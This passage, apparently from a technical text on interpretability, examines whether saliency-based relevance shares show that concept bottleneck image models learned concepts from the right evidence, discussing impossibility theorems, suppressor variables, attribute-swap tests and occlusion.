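A randomised network can reveal that kind of bias. It is more useful to compare the shares than the look of the maps, since two maps can look similar and still divide their relevance differently between regions. Suppose a trained model has a positive share of 65% on CUB. If the same network with random weights scores 20%, most of the share reflects training, but if it scores 60%, most of it comes from the method and the photographs. Alshami and colleagues don't include this comparison, which would be especially helpful for their Guided Grad-CAM results.

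Randomising only the last layer is also useful, because it tests whether the map depends on which concept it is supposed to explain. The playing-card network without concept supervision was a rough equivalent, and its shares were close to a third.

The strongest control is a model whose evidence is known by construction, which leaves only the saliency method to test. In the patch-based bird encoder of Saralajew and colleagues, for example, all the evidence for a concept's score lies inside a single known patch. Someone could draw saliency maps for this encoder and measure how much relevance falls within the patch. A low share would then be an error of the saliency method, whether or not the patch contained the right part of the bird.

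Researchers could also build a model that uses the wrong evidence. For example, they could add a coloured sticker to the corner of every training image that shows the Four of Clubs, and hide the card's symbols so that only the sticker predicts the concept. The card's positive share should then be low and the sticker's high. A saliency method that still gives the card a high share will also give good scores to real models that use the wrong pixels.

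The constructed model should have the same architecture as the one under study, since LRP's composite rules worked better on one kind of network than on another. The patch-based encoder is therefore only a partial test of a method intended for a ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on the sticker images would be a closer match, but it is less certain which evidence that model uses, because a network with access to the whole image may use clues that its designers overlooked.

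## What a high or low share shows about the learned concept

Suppose an encoder has a positive share of 75% and a negative share of 20%, and both figures hold up with several saliency methods. Furby and colleagues would take this as a sign that the encoder has learned the concept from its proper features. Their inference needs four premises:

1. The map shows what the model used.
2. A model that uses the concept's region uses the concept's own features there.
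3. The region contains all the proper evidence for the concept and nothing else.
4. The sampled images are representative of the images people will use the model on.

If one of these is false, the encoder may still have learned the concept, but the shares are no longer good evidence that it has.

### The impossibility theorems

Randomisation tests and disagreements between saliency methods are practical reasons to doubt the first premise, and there is also a mathematical one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that relevance from some popular methods can be no better than random guessing for predicting how a model would respond if a feature changed.

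The result applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the relevances add up to the model's output for the image minus its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the relevance it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

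The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline has some weight outside the range of changes in question. A black baseline meets the second condition for any pixel that isn't nearly black. The class of models must also be rich enough that, for any model in it, another can behave the same way near the image but follow different straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks are rich enough.

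Under these conditions, any relevance can occur with any model behaviour near the current value. For example, suppose a model's input is a single pixel with value 1 and baseline 0. By completeness, the pixel's relevance must be *f*(1) − *f*(0), regardless of how the output changes between 0 and 1.

- Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.8, then stays flat. The relevance is 1, although small changes to the pixel have no effect.
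- Model B's output starts at 1, falls to 0 at 0.8 and climbs back to 1 when the pixel reaches 1. The relevance is 0, although darkening the pixel from 1 to 0.9 halves the output.

Suppose someone has to decide from the relevance alone whether a model responds to small changes in a pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. They measure its sensitivity (how often it detects a response that exists) and its specificity (how often it correctly reports that there is none), each for the least favourable model. For every such test,

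specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the map does equally well.

The same construction works for relevance shares. In a model that adds up a separate function of each pixel, we can choose each pixel's relevance independently of how the model responds to small changes in that pixel. We could therefore build a model that responds to small changes only outside the region but has a positive share of 100% and a negative share of 0%.

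How much this weakens the argument depends on what "used" means in the first premise. Replacing model A's pixel with black lowers the output by 1, exactly as the relevance indicates, but the relevance does not match the effect of adjusting the pixel. In real networks, where pixels interact, it may not match the effect of removal either.

The theorem doesn't apply to methods that aren't complete. Plain gradients are one example, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they answer the question correctly for small enough changes. The LRP rules used for the playing-card shares and the Guided Grad-CAM used for the X-ray shares aren't complete in this sense either. The theorem therefore doesn't count against those results, but that doesn't make the methods reliable.

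Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, which partly answer the possible objection that no training would produce the least favourable model. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether relevance predicted how the network responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The same was true on the three image datasets for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the image.

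The image experiments tested single pixels, whereas a relevance share sums the relevance of thousands. Some errors may cancel in the sum, but errors with a common cause, such as the choice of baseline, won't. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that needs only very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that assign relevance to groups of features. A share also groups pixels, but only after the saliency method has scored them one by one, so the positive result doesn't apply to it.

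Bilodeau and colleagues propose to remedy this by changing the input many times and observing the output. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to test whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with a sensitivity of over 90% and no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could check a whole playing card this way. Researchers instead change the whole region in one or two ways, which is feasible but has no such guarantee.

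### A mark printed on one card

Even a perfect saliency method can't establish the second premise. Suppose a printing fault has left a small red dot in the margin of every Four of Clubs. An encoder that detects only the dot will identify the card perfectly in both the training and the validation images. All its positive relevance falls on the dot, which is on the card, so its positive share is 100%, higher than the typical share for random cards. If someone prints the dot on a Nine of Diamonds, the encoder will misidentify that card as a Four of Clubs.

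Outlining only the card's symbols would expose this encoder, because the dot would be outside the outline. The playing-card maps also offer some informal reassurance, since the most relevant pixels were on the symbols. But a tighter outline can't separate features that occupy the same pixels. For example, "blue crown" and "yellow crown" describe the same part of a bird. An encoder could predict "blue crown" from the pointed shape of a blue jay's crest, and its relevance would still fall inside the correct region.

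The shares can show that an encoder used the crown, but not whether it used the crown's colour. The encoder could instead predict the colour from the shape of the crest, and only the training images can guard against this. If birds with pointed crests had crowns of many colours, the crest would be a poor guide to the colour and the encoder would have to learn something else.

### Evidence outside the heart's outline

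An enlarged heart is a counterexample to the third premise, since some of the evidence for it, the width of the chest, lies outside the heart's outline. Suppose a model measures both widths in centimetres and computes

score = heart width − half the chest width

with a score above zero meaning "enlarged". For a patient with a heart 16 cm wide and a chest 30 cm wide, the score is 16 − 15 = 1. Input×Gradient gives the heart +16 and the chest −15, so the positive share is 100% and the negative share 0%.

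A cruder model might ignore the chest and call any heart wider than 15 cm enlarged. It also gets the first patient right with a positive share of 100%, so the share doesn't distinguish it from the first model. But for a smaller patient with a 14 cm heart and a 26 cm chest, the first model correctly gives 14 − 13 = 1, while the cruder one gives 14 − 15 = −1 and misses the enlarged heart.

With Guided Grad-CAM, which tends to put both signs along an edge, the crude model could even score higher than the correct one, so choosing between them by this score could favor the worse model. If the edges of the heart and the chest received equal amounts of relevance, the positive share would be about 50% for the correct model and about 100% for the crude one.

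If we outlined all the evidence for the concept instead of the heart alone, the region would have to include both sides of the chest. That would raise the chance level and make the test much easier to pass by accident.

The outline may also contain too much. If patients with enlarged hearts often have pacemakers, a model could learn to detect the wire that runs into the heart. The wire is inside the outline, so the model would get a high share even if it ignored the heart's size.

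### Suppressor variables

The chest width is at least informative about the patient's anatomy, but sometimes a good model also needs a pixel that has no connection with the concept. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse this problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, using an example that follows earlier work by Haufe and colleagues.

Let z be 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and let n be noise that affects two pixels equally, such as a change in lighting. The pixel in the concept region is x1 = z + n. The pixel outside it is x2 = n, which is useless for predicting the concept by itself. But the model

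output = x1 − x2 = z + n − n = z

is always right, because it uses x2 to cancel the noise. A feature like x2 is called a suppressor variable. It is the simplest case of the corrections that negative relevance can reflect.

Input×Gradient gives x1 a relevance of x1 and x2 a relevance of −x2. The table shows four images that contain the concept.

| Noise n | x1 | x2 | Relevance inside | Relevance outside | Positive share | Negative share |
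|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | +3 | −2 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 100% | undefined |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 50% | undefined |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 | 0% | 100% |

The model and its output are the same in every row, and the output is always correct. Only the lighting differs, yet the shares range from the best possible to the worst. If n is equally likely to be 2 or −2, both shares average 50%, the same as if relevance were spread evenly over the two pixels. A perfect model would then look as if it had learned nothing about where the concept is.

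The shares also depend on the reference point. With integrated gradients and a baseline of −3 for both pixels, the relevances are +6 and −5 in the first row and +2 and −1 in the last, so both images get perfect shares. With a baseline of 4 for both pixels, both images get the worst possible shares.

Wilming and colleagues extend the example to noise that is only partly shared between the two features. The best possible classifier still gives the second feature, x2, some weight whenever the noise is correlated. They propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. x2 fails this standard, but plain gradients still give it importance. The method from Haufe and colleagues gives it none, because it measures how each feature covaries with the model's output. In the example, x2 has no covariance with the output because the noise has cancelled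 out.

But the model does use x2, because it would get the last row wrong if it used x1 alone. So relevance on x2 is correct if the map is supposed to show what the model used, but misleading if it is supposed to show where the concept is. Relevance shares rest on the assumption that these are the same place. The covariance method avoids the problem by showing only where the concept is, so it can't be used to check whether a model relied on a splint.

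A low positive share doesn't prove that a model has made a mistake. The model may have used the chest's width to judge the heart's size, or corrected for the lighting. A splint is a bad basis for "fracture" because the next patient may not have one, whereas an enlarged heart will always be large relative to the chest. Both kinds of outside evidence lower the share, so someone who knows the subject has to judge which kind the model used.

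### Images outside the sample

The fourth premise is about generalisation. The average playing-card share draws on hundreds of maps for each card, so chance variation is a minor concern. But all the images show the same pack, and the validation images come from the same program as the training images, so a dot printed on a card would appear in both sets. The shares can't show whether the encoder would recognise the Four of Clubs from another pack.

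A mean share can also hide failures on individual images in the sample. A mean of 75% could come from a share of 75% in every image, or from 100% in three quarters of them and 0% in the rest.

CUB's standard test photographs show the same 200 species as its training photographs, so they can't be used to detect a model that has memorised each species' list of concepts. To detect such models, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) made pictures in *SUB* of birds that don't match their species' list.

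### Swapping one attribute

Each picture in SUB shows a familiar species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators prompted for this bird tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images at once from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird on which a yellow crown is easier to draw. Such generators make an image by removing noise in many small steps. In the early steps, they averaged the noise predicted for the two images wherever the predictions were similar, then gradually let the images diverge. They discarded the second image.

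For each species-attribute pair, the researchers generated 500 pictures and used a question-answering model to keep the 50 that showed the new attribute most clearly. People then checked samples and removed unreliable attributes and pairs. The final set has 38,400 images of 33 species. When volunteers chose which attribute a picture showed from the possible options, they picked the new one 94.0% of the time and did not pick the old one 96.8% of the time.

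The test's S⁺ score is the percentage of images in which a model reports the new attribute, and its S⁻ score is the percentage in which the model doesn't report the replaced one. Alshami and colleagues ran the test on the six CUB models whose positive shares they had measured. The last column shows the percentage of images in which a model still reports the replaced attribute (100% minus S⁻).

| Model | S⁺: reports the new attribute | S⁻: doesn't report the old one | Still reports the old one |
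|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 28% | 61% | 39% |
| CEM | 33% | 52% | 48% |
| MCBM | 33% | 59% | 41% |
| AR-CBM | 34% | 50% | 50% |
| SCBM-A | 34% | 52% | 48% |
| SCBM-G | 31% | 51% | 49% |

An S⁺ of 50% is a baseline only for a model that answers at random, though both papers describe an S⁺ below 50% as worse than chance. A model that reports few concepts of any kind will have a low S⁺ and a high S⁻. In the original tests, for example, a model with a separate network for each concept had an S⁺ of 0.4% and an S⁻ of 100%.

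Comparing the first column with the last is more informative. All six models reported the old attribute, which was no longer there, more often than the new one. A general tendency to under-report concepts does not easily explain this, since it would lower both figures. The simplest explanation is that the models recognised the species and reported its usual attributes. The comparison is rough, because the old and new attributes are different mixes of concepts and models may report some concepts more readily than others. MCBM's S⁺ also varied widely between training runs.

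The labels seem to matter here too. In tests by Bader and colleagues, an independently trained bottleneck model with class-level labels reported the new attribute in 41% of images and the old one in 48%. The same kind of model trained on labels for each photograph reported the new attribute in 33% and the old one in 26%. It detected the new attribute less often, but still reported it more often than the old one, which was missing from the image.

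Bader and colleagues found an S⁻ of 87% for CEM, compared with 52% in the later tests. Their CEM also had lower concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs (81% compared with 96%). The more accurate model may have relied more on recognising species, although the two were also built and trained differently.

These tests are useful because they bear on the second premise, which the shares can't test. A swap changes the property but leaves the evidence in the same place. An encoder that predicts "blue crown" from the crest would put its relevance in the right place and still fail the test. The test also doesn't need a saliency method or an outline.

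A failure doesn't show what the model used instead. The pictures are also synthetic, and an encoder trained on photographs may do worse on them for reasons unrelated to the swap. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing species whose generated pictures a CUB-trained classifier always recognised. This shows that the species remained recognisable, but not that every concept did. Running the encoders on generated birds with nothing swapped would help separate the effect of the swap from that of using synthetic pictures. The comparison with people is also slightly unfair, because people chose one attribute from a list while the bottleneck models made a yes-or-no prediction for each concept. The gap between people and models is so large that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

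### Covering part of the image

Another way to test the first premise directly is to cover part of the image and see which predictions change. Furby did this with Concept Removal Accuracy, a measure from earlier work by Heidemann and colleagues. For a concept i and a covered region j, it is

R(i, j) = correct "present" predictions of i that become "absent" when j is covered / all correct "present" predictions of i

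Despite its name, R measures how often predictions change, not how often they are right. If each concept depends only on its own region, R is 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. Furby also covered every concept region except one. The model should then predict only the visible concept.

The encoders for random cards and poker cards came close to this ideal. Covering a card made the encoder stop predicting that card and left the other two almost unaffected. This supports the interpretation of their high positive shares without relying on LRP. With class-level labels, the predictions for most cards didn't change when Furby covered them. The exceptions were the three cards with high positive shares, though the predictions for two of them, the Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades, didn't always change.

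The chest X-ray result was less expected, because covering a finding's outline usually left correct predictions unchanged. Support devices were a clear exception. Concept Removal Accuracy counts only correct predictions, so it leaves out cases like the earlier example map, in which the encoder missed the device. When the encoder did detect a device, it seems to have relied on the device itself.

A model may depend on a region even if covering it doesn't change the prediction. In the class-level cards, the Two and the Four always appear together. An encoder that predicts "Two of Hearts" when it detects either card will still do so when only one is covered. Only covering both would reveal that it depends on them. The actual encoders behaved much like this, since their prediction of the Two never changed.

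The cover itself can also act as evidence for a concept. On CUB, Furby covered the marked body parts with black circles. The model still predicted "black underparts" and a black upper tail whichever part he covered, because the circles looked like black plumage. The larger circles changed 13.1% of correct predictions, and circles with half the radius changed 5.8%. These rates were about the same whichever part the circles covered.

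Covering part of an image can also lower a prediction because the image no longer resembles the training data. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), which proposes a similar test, argues that this is a minor problem because the mask covers only a fraction of the image. Alshami and colleagues are less confident and chose SUB partly to avoid such artefacts. With the random cards, covering a different card serves as a control. It adds a similar patch but hardly affects the prediction, so the patch alone can't explain the result.

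For other images, Yan and colleagues control for this by removing an area of similar size elsewhere on the same object. For CEM, removing the right region had the larger effect in only 51% of cases on a set of everyday objects and 54% on celebrity faces, barely better than chance. The figure was 83% on computer-drawn birds. Without the control, a fall in the concept's value could have been mistaken for evidence that CEM used the right region.

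Covering doesn't settle the second premise, because it removes the printed dot along with the rest of the card. Here is how three encoders for the Four of Clubs would respond to each test:

| The encoder detects | Positive share | Cover the Four of Clubs | Cover the other cards | Change the symbols, keep the dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The club symbols | high | prediction changes | no change | prediction changes |
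| The printed dot | high | prediction changes | no change | no change |
| A card that always appears with it | low | no change | prediction changes | no change |

Only the last test separates the first two encoders.

None of these tests solves the problem of suppressor variables. In the last row of the noise table, setting the outside pixel to zero changes the output from 1 to −1, which wrongly indicates that the concept is absent. Wilming and colleagues prove more generally that two standard tests, one that removes features and one that shuffles their values between examples, both assign importance to the suppressor. A perfect model would therefore seem to rely on the wrong pixel whether we used a saliency map or masked the pixels.

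### Training on the score

Once people use a score to judge models, they may be tempted to train models to improve it. After such training, the score is still good evidence only if raising it requires changing what the model relies on.

As described earlier, Yan and colleagues trained a bottleneck model with outlined regions, and on CUB the matching and grounding objectives greatly raised its localisation score but barely changed how often the right region mattered more than another one. The model's concept score is the average of a map of evidence, and its Grad-CAM map is the positive part of that map, apart from a constant. The two objectives therefore act on the same quantity that the localisation test measures.

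The test images come without outlines, so a model that scores high on them must have learned to find the beak in new photographs. It hasn't necessarily learned to base its prediction of the beak's shape on the beak.

A high share is a much weaker sign that a model uses the right evidence when models are trained to have one. Suppose that, without training on regions, 90% of models that use the right evidence have a high share, compared with 20% of those that don't. If half of all models use the right evidence, a high share raises the probability that a particular model does from 50% to 82%. If everyone then trains on the share and the figures become 99% and 95%, a high share raises that probability to only 51%.

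The same applies, more weakly, to selection. Researchers also optimise the share when they train fifty encoders and keep the one with the highest share, or try several saliency methods and report the most favourable result.

Training on the right regions may make models use them, but showing this requires a different test. When Yan and colleagues added the perturbation objective, removing the right region on CUB lowered the concept's value 9.5 times as much, on average, as it did without the objective. But this is close to what the objective rewards. The test fills the removed area with a plain average colour instead of the blurred and noisy mixture used in training, so the model hasn't merely learned to respond to one kind of patch. On CUB, though, training and the test both remove squares around the same marked points.

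Attribute swaps would be a more independent check, because training with the outlines or the removals does not teach a model to tell a yellow crown from a blue one. If a model were trained on swapped birds, the test would need attributes or species that had no swaps in the training images to remain independent.
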